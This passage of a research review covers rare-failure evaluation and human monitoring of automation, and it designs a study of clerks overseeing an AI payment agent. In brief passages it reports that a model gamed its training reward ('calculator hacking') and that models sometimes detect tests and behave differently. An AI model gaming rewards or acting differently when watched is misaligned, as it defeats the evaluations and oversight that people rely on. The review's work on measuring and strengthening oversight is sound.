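Most of these tests measured the probability that a language model would produce one particular sentence, because that probability can be computed directly. But a user could get the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The errors were much smaller, but this test covered only fairly common behaviour because it sampled at most 500 answers per query. In all of the tests, the later queries came from the same source as the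 earlier ones, but real users may change what they ask once they learn what a model can do.

Angell and colleagues addressed the first weakness by using their own estimates, which cover any answer that a judging program classifies as harmful. They estimated the risk for 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests and accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. This was a much easier test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The random split also probably put versions of the same request in both groups.

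Other researchers have focused on measuring the rare events themselves. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probabilities of individual events precisely, which could improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from statistical physics and chemistry, but their experiments mostly concern the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories.

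The studies above checked their estimates against larger samples or not at all. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with actual rates after release. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for rates that changed a lot.

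The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the production system, such as how replies were generated or how software tools behaved. If the simulation had matched production perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The simulation therefore needed realistic situations as well as the same mix of situations as in production.

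This method does not accelerate testing, so the 3/n bound limits it. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the upper bound after 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour.

### Why weighting leaves the miss rate wrong

Importance sampling requires *f(x)* to be the same in the test and in the field. The warehouse robot meets this requirement if its camera fails in 4% of operations in glare, whether glare comes every second operation or once in 1,000. Language models may not always meet it. Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. In their simulations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. In one of Mao's five conditions, the length of models' explanations of a failure also varied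 with how common failures were, though word count is a crude measure of safety-relevant behavior.

Human operators clearly do not meet the requirement. Their probability of missing a failure depends on the situation *x* and on their history *h*, which includes how often the machine has failed, how recently, and what they know about it:

estimated rate of missed failures = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × f(x) × m(x, h)

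The weights correct for how often the situations occur, but *h* remains the history of somebody who has watched an accelerated test.

Suppose an operator supervises the robot during the 2,000 test operations and misses 12 of the 40 failures, or 30%. The weighted estimate is 12 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1.2 missed failures in 100,000 operations. Dividing this by the estimated failure rate of 4 in 100,000 gives 30% again, because every failure has the same weight, which cancels out. The weighting lowers the failure rate from one in 50 operations to one in 25,000 but leaves the miss rate unchanged.

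Weighting can still correct for a difference between the mix of failures in a test and the mix in the field. Suppose half of the failures in a test are conspicuous and half are subtle, and operators miss 10% of the conspicuous ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Their miss rate in the test is 30%. If 90% of failures in the field are conspicuous, the weighted miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%. But the 10% and the 50% both come from people who expected failures, and either could be much higher in the field.

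Treating history as part of the situation would solve the problem in principle but not in practice. Each trial would be a whole sequence of operations, and the weight would compare the probability of that sequence in the field with its probability in the test. The test would therefore have to include some histories like those in the field. At one failure in 50 operations, the probability of 25,000 operations without a failure is 0.98^25,000, or about 10^−219, so an accelerated test at that rate will practically never contain such a run. A tester could create one by lowering the failure rate, but would then need as many operations as in plain testing.

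Forecasting from the worst cases has the same limitation. A researcher could estimate how likely operators are to miss each of 100 faults, then extrapolate to the most easily missed fault among 10,000. Jones and colleagues can do this for queries because a query's elicitation probability does not depend on how many other queries the model receives. But an operator who has seen 100 faults in an afternoon would probably be more likely to catch the next one than an operator who has seen none in a year.

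### Modelling where the operator looks

A model of the operator could fill this gap if it correctly described how experience affects detection. Wickens and colleagues tried this with N-SEEV (noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value), a computer model of how pilots notice events. They compared its predictions with the miss rates from their pooled simulator studies.

The older part of the model, SEEV, simulates where a pilot looks. Each area of the cockpit, including the view outside, attracts the eye according to a weighted sum:

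attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

*Salience* is how much the area stands out, and *effort* is how far the eye has to move to reach it. *Expectancy* depends on how often the area changes (its bandwidth). *Value* is the importance of the task multiplied by the area's relevance to it. Pilots therefore look often at an instrument that changes constantly and matters for keeping the aircraft level. Earlier studies found that SEEV accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots of light aircraft divided their time between areas, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

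N-SEEV then adds an event that the pilot should notice, with its own salience, expectancy and value. The simulated eye moves about twice a second. The time until it reaches the event depends on where it was looking when the event began, so the researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each condition to get a distribution of times. They counted a miss if the eye had not reached the event within 7.5 seconds.

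The modelers set the event's expectancy to 0 for a first failure and to 0.2 for later failures. A simplified version of the model shows why this difference matters. The eye makes about 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. If each has the same independent probability *a* of landing on the event, the miss rate is (1 − a)^15. Roughly halving that probability, from 9.3% to 4.5%, raises the miss rate from 23% to 50%.

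Across six conditions, the predicted and observed miss rates had a correlation of .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. The six conditions formed three pairs, and for each pair the researchers report the ratio of observed to predicted change in the miss rate. The last column gives the predicted change, calculated from this ratio.

| Comparison | Observed change in miss rate | Observed ÷ predicted | Implied prediction |
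|---|---|---|---|
| Later events: inside the cockpit instead of outside | 18 points | 1.7 | 11 points |
| Events outside: first instead of later | 27 points | 2.7 | 10 points |
| First events outside: with the highway in the sky instead of without | 22 points | 0.95 | 23 points |

The correlation is weak evidence for the model. Even if the six points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .73 would run from about −.20 to .97. They are not independent, because later events outside the window appear to supply one condition in each of the first two pairs. The researchers took the 7.5-second limit from an earlier experiment, but they acknowledge that it also gave the best correlation with the pooled miss rates, so the model was partly fitted to the data used to test it. The best prediction was for the highway in the sky, the comparison for which they had adjusted the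 most settings by hand.

N-SEEV's predictions were least accurate for the difference between first and later events, the comparison that matters most for rare failures. It predicted that pilots would miss about 10 percentage points more first events than later ones, but the observed difference was 27 points. Wickens and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the highway-in-the-sky display inflated the observed difference. Without it the difference is only about 10 points, so the model's prediction may have been about right. The other is that a first failure differs in kind from later ones, because a pilot who has never considered that something could fail may behave quite differently from one who thinks it unlikely. Lowering expectancy from 0.2 to 0 in an additive formula would not capture this. If so, the model would underestimate misses in systems that almost never fail.

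Even if the first explanation is right, N-SEEV does not convert a failure rate into a miss rate. The researchers chose expectancy values of 0 and 0.2 to stand for "truly surprising" and "somewhat surprising". A failure that happens once a month and one that happens once in a career could both be assigned 0. Anyone who wanted a miss rate for a failure that occurs once in 25,000 operations would have to choose the expectancy value themselves, because the model does not determine it.

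The model also covers only the first step in catching a failure. It assumes that a pilot who looks at the event in time will notice it. In Manzey and colleagues' study, 11 students opened every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis, and they would have counted as successes under N-SEEV.

Wickens and colleagues also used N-SEEV to predict how pilots would perform with equipment that airlines had not yet introduced. The model predicted that pilots who had to monitor a cockpit display of nearby traffic would miss 52% of unexpected events outside the window, and 83% if they also had to deal with an engine failure. Both predictions assume a single pilot. They are useful as a warning that the combination is dangerous and needs testing with real pilots, but they are too uncertain to use in calculating accident risk.

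### Modelling lapses and caution

As Wickens and colleagues used it, N-SEEV does not account for how long the pilot has been watching. McCarley (2025) addresses time on watch in *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement*. He argues that the most popular theory, in which sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, is at best qualitative and vague. The theory predicts that detection will fall, but not by how much. A computational model must specify the steps that lead to each response, so researchers can compare its predictions with data.

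Related models show how this works. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, observers are either attentive or inattentive on any given trial. Attentive observers compare what they see with a criterion, as in ordinary signal detection theory, while inattentive ones guess. For a task with a single criterion, if observers are inattentive on a share *L* of trials and then report a signal with probability *g*, the miss rate is

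miss rate = (1 − L) × miss rate when attentive + L × (1 − g)

Researchers can distinguish lapses of attention from a stricter criterion by varying the strength of the signal. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 misses 16% of signals at the start of a watch and 30% at the end. The increase could come from lapses on 18% of trials, with the observer reporting a signal on 5% of those, or from a rise in the criterion to 0.48 with no lapses. If the signal is obvious enough to raise sensitivity to 5, an observer with the higher criterion misses almost none, but one with the lapses still misses 17%.

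Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, did this in an online experiment, comparing the first and last four minutes of a watch. They found decisive evidence that lapses increased, strong evidence that people became more cautious about reporting a signal, and very little evidence that sensitivity fell. Under the two-boundary model, the decrement was also explained by lapses and caution, along with a change in how people guess. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* is a commentary that reanalyses data from 553 people on a different task. It argues that increased lapses and caution are general causes of the decrement.

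These results help explain why detection declines during a watch, but not how it depends on the failure rate. To predict a field miss rate, a model would also need a rule for how lapses and the criterion change as failures become rarer. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025) begins to address this by relating a person's effort in a vigilance task to the context they infer.

The choice of rule can greatly change the predicted miss rate. The operator in the earlier example missed 30% of the robot's failures when it failed once in 50 operations. If lapses caused the extra misses, and they depend only on how long the operator has been watching, the miss rate will still be 30% when the robot fails once in 25,000 operations. If the operator instead adjusts the criterion to the failure rate according to the ideal-observer formula, the criterion rises from 0.48 to about 3.6, and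 the miss rate exceeds 99%. Even an operator who makes only three-quarters of that adjustment, roughly as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did, misses about 97%. Both models fit the accelerated test equally well, so a researcher can choose between them only by measuring detection at other, much lower failure rates.

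## Designing a vigilance study that matches field conditions

No experiment can reproduce a job in every respect, so researchers have to choose which features to match. These choices constrain one another. For instance, a study with a lower failure rate needs more participants, and it may have to use novices to get enough of them.

### What to estimate

To estimate the miss rate in a particular job, researchers have to match every field condition that affects it, including how often failures occur and how long operators have used the system. If they are comparing detection with two interfaces instead, they need to match only the conditions that would change the difference in detection.

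Estimating a miss rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points takes 93 people if each faces one failure. Comparing two interfaces takes about 160 people in total if one raises detection from 60% to 80%. Estimating a single miss rate takes fewer people, but the 10-point margin accounts only for chance, not for the effect of participants expecting a failure.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assess human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors and decide whether to override them, or rely on it selectively enough that person and AI together do better than either alone.

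Studies of takeovers need to record how quickly and how well people regain control, and studies of error detection need to record hits and false alarms. To find out whether a person and an AI do better together, researchers also need to know how each performs alone. Suppose an AI system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and its overseer corrects 6 of them but overrides 8 correct decisions. The overseer has detected 60% of the errors, but 12 of the final decisions are wrong, compared with 10 if the AI had worked alone.

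### The failure rate and what participants expect

Once researchers know what they want to estimate, they need the field failure rate per operation and per hour to work out how closely the study can match it. If the study cannot match that rate, they should usually keep the normal pace of work and accept fewer failures, because speeding up the work can itself affect detection.

A study needs to match more than the reliability of the automation used in the field, because equally reliable systems can differ in how often they fail silently. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants looked for mines with an automated aid. Both versions of the aid were right on 83% of trials. One missed 11 of every 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms in every 50 trials without a mine, while the other missed 5 and raised 12 false alarms. Silent failures were therefore more than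 twice as common with the first version.

Participants can learn what a failure looks like from labelled examples, which leaves their first automation failure for the main session.

The instructions should match what operators hear at work. Operators are normally warned that the system can make mistakes, not that it will make one today. If researchers don't know how much the wording matters, they can test it. In the mine experiment, for example, one group was told about the aid's tendency to miss mines or raise false alarms, and another was not.

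A longer period of reliable use before the first failure gives participants more time to develop trust, but experience in a laboratory can justify only limited trust. By the 3/*n* rule, a participant who has seen 120 correct operations and no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 operations without a failure. Researchers who want participants with that much experience can recruit people who already use the system at work. Otherwise, they can spread the study over several weeks, or vary the number of reliable operations between groups to see whether it matters.

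The time of the failure should also vary. If it always comes in the last five minutes, participants may learn this from one another, and researchers can't tell whether people miss the failure because they are tired or because it is hard to notice.

### The work and the people who do it

If operators in the field answer messages or manage other equipment while they monitor, participants in the study should do the same. Researchers should score these other tasks too, because a participant can catch every failure by neglecting them.

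The automation in a study should also do as much of the task as it does in the field. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch et al. of automation that can range from only gathering information to also analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out the action. As automation did more, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at resuming control after a failure. This is called the *lumberjack effect*, because higher trees fall harder. An experiment with an aid that only recommends actions could therefore underestimate how badly people cope when a system that also carries them out fails.

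A study of a professional job should ideally use professionals, but there may be too few of them. A study with 20 people per group and one failure each has only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%. One compromise is to use a large group of novices to compare interfaces, then test a smaller group of professionals, mainly to check whether their miss rate is very different. As with an accelerated failure rate, the comparison is safest when the interfaces differ only in how easily people recognise a failure.

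The equipment has to reproduce the properties that matter for the task, but it doesn't have to look real in every detail. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of doctors using chicken breasts to practise guiding a needle into a blood vessel with ultrasound. Chicken breasts look nothing like a patient, but they have the right physical properties for the task. The equivalent in a monitoring study is to preserve the information that reveals a failure and the effort needed to find it. A photorealistic control room will not help if an unrealistically bright light shows participants where to look.

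### What counts as an automation failure

Researchers also have to choose which kinds of failure to use, and this is still disputed. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2023) started the dispute in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which published a series of commentaries in 2024.

Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* summarises the view that a definition of automation failure is too narrow if it covers only faults in the automation itself, and too broad if it covers every human misconception about it. Proponents of this view use the Boeing 737 MAX as their main example of what they call a *systemic automation failure*, because its automation worked as designed but received false data from a sensor.

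Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, contrasts systemic failures with elementary ones, such as a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power. In some systemic failures, two automatic systems work against each other, or the automation hides a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that keeps refilling a leaking tank holds the level steady while the leak gets worse. Most of the classic experiments used much simpler failures, such as an aid that failed to detect a shifted gauge.

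The situation-awareness researcher Mica Endsley defended the earlier findings in the exchange. The case for them is good, because an operator who has stopped looking at a display will miss a problem there whatever caused it. Evidence about when people stop looking should therefore apply to both kinds of failure.

This defence is weaker for recognition. Suppose operators look at 60% of failures in time, whether the failures are elementary or systemic. If they recognise 95% of the elementary failures they look at but only 50% of the systemic ones, they detect 57% of all elementary failures and 30% of all systemic ones. An experiment with elementary failures could correctly identify why attention drifts and still badly underestimate the miss rate in a plant where most failures are systemic.

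According to one commentary, experimenters randomise failures without regard to the task's context. Randomising them this way can make competent operators look careless. Suppose a clerk oversees software that pays invoices. Suppliers whose details have recently changed send 5% of the invoices but account for 80% of the wrong payments. A clerk who checks only those invoices can catch up to 80% of the errors by reading one invoice in 20. If an experimenter scatters errors at random over all invoices, the same clerk can catch only about 5% of them.

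Randomising when failures occur stops participants from learning their timing and keeps time on watch from being confounded with the kind of work people are doing. Experimenters can keep both advantages by listing the operations in which a particular failure could plausibly occur and choosing among them at random. The list must include many operations that turn out normally, or participants will be able to predict the failure from the context.

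*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human-factors specialists is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is working as designed but still causing a safety problem. For an experimenter, this means describing each failure by both its cause and what appears on the screen. But the cause also limits what the screen can show. If the automation accepts a false sensor reading, an interface that accurately displays the automation's state will display the false reading.

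In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) doubts that safety research needs a classification of failures to make progress. She asks who would decide that a design is "overly complex", and whether some systemic failures should count as the organisation's failure to test. She also worries that investigators will blame the technology or the operator depending on the label. She suggests letting labels overlap instead, and accepts that even an imperfect list could help people test systems. Overlapping labels are enough for an experimenter, who needs a varied set of failures but does not have to decide who is to blame for them.

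van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, note that Skraaning and Jamieson group failures by the visible symptoms of design problems, to help people design training scenarios. They propose a complementary classification built on an older distinction between skilled routine, following rules and reasoning from knowledge. That distinction could matter in an experiment, because an operator may handle one failure with a familiar procedure but have to work out what another one means.

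Cooke would widen the concept further by studying how the whole system of people and machines responds. She describes a simulated space mission in which researchers introduced problems, such as an asteroid strike on the moon, and recorded who talked to whom, where vehicles were and how two participants' heart rates varied. They looked for sudden changes in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable these recordings were, as signs that the team had reorganised. This method can show how a problem spreads through a team, but researchers would still need to measure separately whether anyone had identified the failure.

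Cooke also reports an experiment by Demir and colleagues (2021) that is more directly useful for studies of AI. Teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. One member was an actor playing an AI system that sometimes misunderstood requests. At other times, part of the display failed. Teams worked around the display failures by sharing information, but they overcame the AI's failures only when they kept repeating the request. Many gave up and missed the photograph, and some participants assumed they were at fault because the AI should know better. Researchers should therefore describe an AI system to participants as its users would normally hear it described, since calling it "software" or "an intelligent teammate" could change what people do when it fails.

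Studying whole teams requires more participants, because the team becomes the unit of analysis. If a comparison of two groups needs 82 observations in each, teams of three require 492 people. In a newer series of experiments at Halden in Norway, Skraaning's group tests nuclear operators one at a time in a compact reactor simulator, using scenarios with systemic failures. Testing operators individually makes the studies easier to run, but it can't show whether a colleague would have caught what one operator missed.

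### Feedback, deception and debriefing

Feedback should follow the pattern of the job. If operators hear about needless stops but not about missed failures, participants should too.

Researchers have to withhold some information to keep the failure a surprise. They can state in the consent form that they will explain some details only at the end. This is easier to justify than claiming that the automation never fails, and closer to what most operators are told. An independent ethics board should decide whether participants are told enough to consent.

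The longer a study runs, the harder it is to keep the planned failure secret. If 10% of participants hear about the failure beforehand and all of them catch it, the study will measure a detection rate of 64% when the true rate is 60%. Researchers can recruit people who are unlikely to know one another, and check for leaks by seeing whether the detection rate rises from week to week.

The interviewer should begin the debriefing with an open question about whether anything unusual happened, then ask whether the participant expected a failure, and show them the failure last. If the interviewer showed it first, some participants would probably remember noticing it when they had not. The interviewer should then give participants a full explanation and the chance to withdraw their data.

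### Three workable designs

Researchers can choose from three practical designs to study rare failures. The table gives an example of each for a single interface. In the first, every participant monitors for 160 minutes. In the other two, participants monitor for eight or nine hours spread over several days.

| Design | What it estimates | Example and cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late failure per person, with many people | Miss rate for a failure after a limited period of reliable use | 82 people, about 220 hours of monitoring | Too little experience with the system, so the miss rate may be too low |
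| A long low-rate phase, then a high-rate phase | How much the same people improve when failures become common | 40 people with 2 failures in 8 hours, then 12 in an hour; 360 hours | Practice and tiredness change along with the rate |
| Several groups at different rates, with a fitted curve | How the miss rate changes with the failure rate | 3 groups of 40 people for 8 hours each, at 0.25, 2.5 and 25 failures an hour; 960 hours | The curve may have the wrong shape below the lowest rate |

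In the two-phase design, the low-rate phase has to come first, because people who have just seen 12 failures in an hour will not treat the next one as rare. A control group that stays at the low rate throughout would show how much people change through practice or tiredness alone. That group needs many more participants than the main one, since each person in it sees few failures.

Of the three designs, only the one with several groups measures how the miss rate changes with the failure rate, which a researcher needs to know to extrapolate, but its predictions can still be imprecise. Suppose participants miss roughly 40% of failures on average and people's true miss rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a researcher fits a straight line between the miss rate and the logarithm of the failure rate, and extends it to Craig's one signal in 80 hours, the 95% confidence interval is about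 18 points either side of the prediction. This interval assumes the line stays straight down to a failure rate 20 times lower than any in the study.

A study with frequent failures also needs many different types of failure. Mole and colleagues warn that participants who repeatedly encounter a few types may become highly practised at responding to those types. In the group with 25 failures an hour, each person would encounter 200 failures. If there were only four types, practice alone could make this group much better at catching them than the other groups.

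### A worked protocol for people supervising an AI agent

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that checks and pays invoices. A clerk watches it work and can hold any payment. The agent handles 60 invoices an hour and makes one wrong payment in about 5,000, or about one every 83 hours. The company wants to know whether clerks would catch more wrong payments if the evidence for each payment appeared beside it instead of in a separate record that they have to open.

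The researchers expect clerks to catch 60% of wrong payments with the present screen and want to be able to detect a rise to 80%. With one failure per person, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.8 and p̄ is their average, 0.7. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The study would need 82 people per group, or 356 per group to detect a rise to only 70%. Fisher's exact test is more conservative than the chi-square test assumed here, and would require about 91 people per group to detect the rise to 80%.

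The researchers recruit 92 clerks per group, or 184 in all, to allow for losing 10% of them. They look for clerks who have used the agent at work for about 40 hours. At the field failure rate, about six in ten of these clerks would never have encountered a wrong payment, so most bring real experience of an agent that has not yet failed. The researchers assign the clerks to the two screens at random.

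| Stage | Length | What clerks do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, training | 30 minutes | Check invoices by hand and study labelled examples of wrong payments |
| Day 1, monitoring | 70 minutes | Watch the agent pay 70 invoices correctly while answering suppliers' emails |
| Day 2, monitoring | 90 minutes | Do the same with 90 invoices, one of which the agent pays wrongly between the 51st and the 80th |
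| Day 2, interview | 15 minutes | Say what they noticed, then hear the full purpose of the study |

The study's failure rate is one in 160 operations, or one in 2 hours 40 minutes of monitoring, which is about 31 times the field rate. During the study, each clerk watches the agent handle between 120 and 149 invoices correctly before the failure occurs.

There are four types of wrong payment, and 23 clerks in each group get each type:

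- The agent misreads the amount on a scanned invoice.
- A supplier database gives the agent an old bank account number.
- Another automatic system has already paid the invoice, and the agent pays it again.
- The agent treats a shipping notice as proof that the goods arrived.

Only the misread amount is an elementary failure. Collections of real incidents can suggest more failures to plant. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 publicly documented incidents, comparing cases in which agents had more and less autonomy. For each type of failure, it examines what people could understand, observe, control or repair when the failure arose. The researchers should ask the same about every failure they plant. But they can't use the incident counts to decide how often to plant each type, because the counts reflect which failures became public.

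Before the main study, 20 other clerks examine each wrong payment, knowing that something may be wrong. If many can't find the problem even then, a miss in the main study would be weak evidence of poor monitoring. The software then places each failure at random among invoices where it could plausibly occur. For example, the old account number appears only with a supplier whose record has recently changed, and each clerk also sees at least ten such suppliers whose payments are correct.

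The agent releases each payment after five minutes unless the clerk holds it. A clerk scores a hit by holding the incorrect payment within that time and giving a reason that identifies the problem. The software logs which records the clerk opened and how many correct payments they held. After a needless hold, the clerk receives a complaint from the supplier, but nothing happens after a miss. Every clerk gets a fixed fee, because a bonus for catching incorrect payments would lead clerks to expect some.

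The researchers write down their exclusion criteria before the study starts. They exclude clerks who don't finish the training, who leave before the failure occurs or whose software breaks down before then. They keep clerks who ignored the screen, since inattention is part of what the study measures. They also keep clerks who say afterwards that they suspected a failure. Clerks who caught the failure are more likely to say this, so if one screen helps more clerks catch it, excluding them would remove more successes from the group using that screen.

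The main analysis uses a chi-square test without a continuity correction to compare the share of clerks in each group who scored a hit. Suppose 49 of 82 clerks succeed with the old screen and 66 of 82 with the new one. The difference is 21 percentage points (p = 0.004), with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 34. The company can be fairly confident that the new screen helps under these conditions, but not that it helps by as much as 20 points. A second analysis uses logistic regression to adjust for the type of failure. With about 20 clerks per type in each group, it could detect a very large difference between types but not a moderate one.

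The result is weaker evidence about the field miss rate. The old screen's miss rate is 40%, with a confidence interval of roughly 30% to 51% that accounts only for chance. The clerks also knew that the payments were simulated and that researchers would review their work. They met a failure much sooner than most clerks would in the field, so the company should treat 40% as a rough figure that could well be too low.

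### Adding a second failure

Adding a second wrong payment near the end would let the researchers recruit fewer clerks, provided clerks were as likely to catch it as the first. If the correlation between a clerk's two results were 0.17, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in clerks' true detection rates, the study would need about 48 clerks per group instead of 82.

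However, a clerk who catches the first wrong payment will probably watch more closely afterwards. Suppose this raises detection of the second failure to 85% with the old screen and 90% with the new one. Averaged over both failures, the difference between the screens shrinks from 20 points to 12.5. With 82 clerks per group, the chance of detecting that difference falls from 80% to about 76%, even though the researchers have twice as many observations.

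The second failure alone is also a poor basis for comparing the screens. A clerk who missed the first silent failure doesn't know it happened, and so meets the second as if it were the first. If 60% of clerks detected the first failure with the old screen and 80% with the new one, more of the new-screen group have been alerted. That group may do better at the second failure because of what they learned from the first, rather than because the screen helps them at that moment.

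A second failure is still worth adding if the researchers want to know how experiencing one failure affects the response to the next. They should base the main comparison on the first failure alone and plan the sample size for that comparison. They also need another group whose only failure comes at the time of the second failure, so that they can separate the effect of an earlier failure from that of a longer watch. Even with these measures, the interview is less reliable because clerks have to recall the first failure after dealing with another.

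### What to report

To judge whether a result applies to a particular workplace, readers need the following information:

- the field failure rate and where the figure comes from, with the study's own rate per operation, per hour and per person
- how many operations and hours passed before the first failure, and how many failures participants had already met in training or at work
- the exact wording of the instructions and the consent form on how reliable the automation was
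- each failure used, what caused it, why it arose at that point, what participants could see and how long they had to respond
- how much of the work the automation did, what other tasks participants had and how well they performed them
- participants' experience in the job and with the system, and how the researchers recruited them
- what feedback and payment participants received, including any penalty for a false alarm
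- the definition of a detection, and the number of failures and detections for each type of failure and each interface
- the number of false alarms and of normal operations in which one could have occurred
- the number of people excluded from each group, with reasons, and how many said that they had expected a failure
- the formula behind any estimate for the field, and the lowest failure rate at which the researchers measured detection
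- the known differences from field conditions, and whether each would probably raise or lower the miss rate
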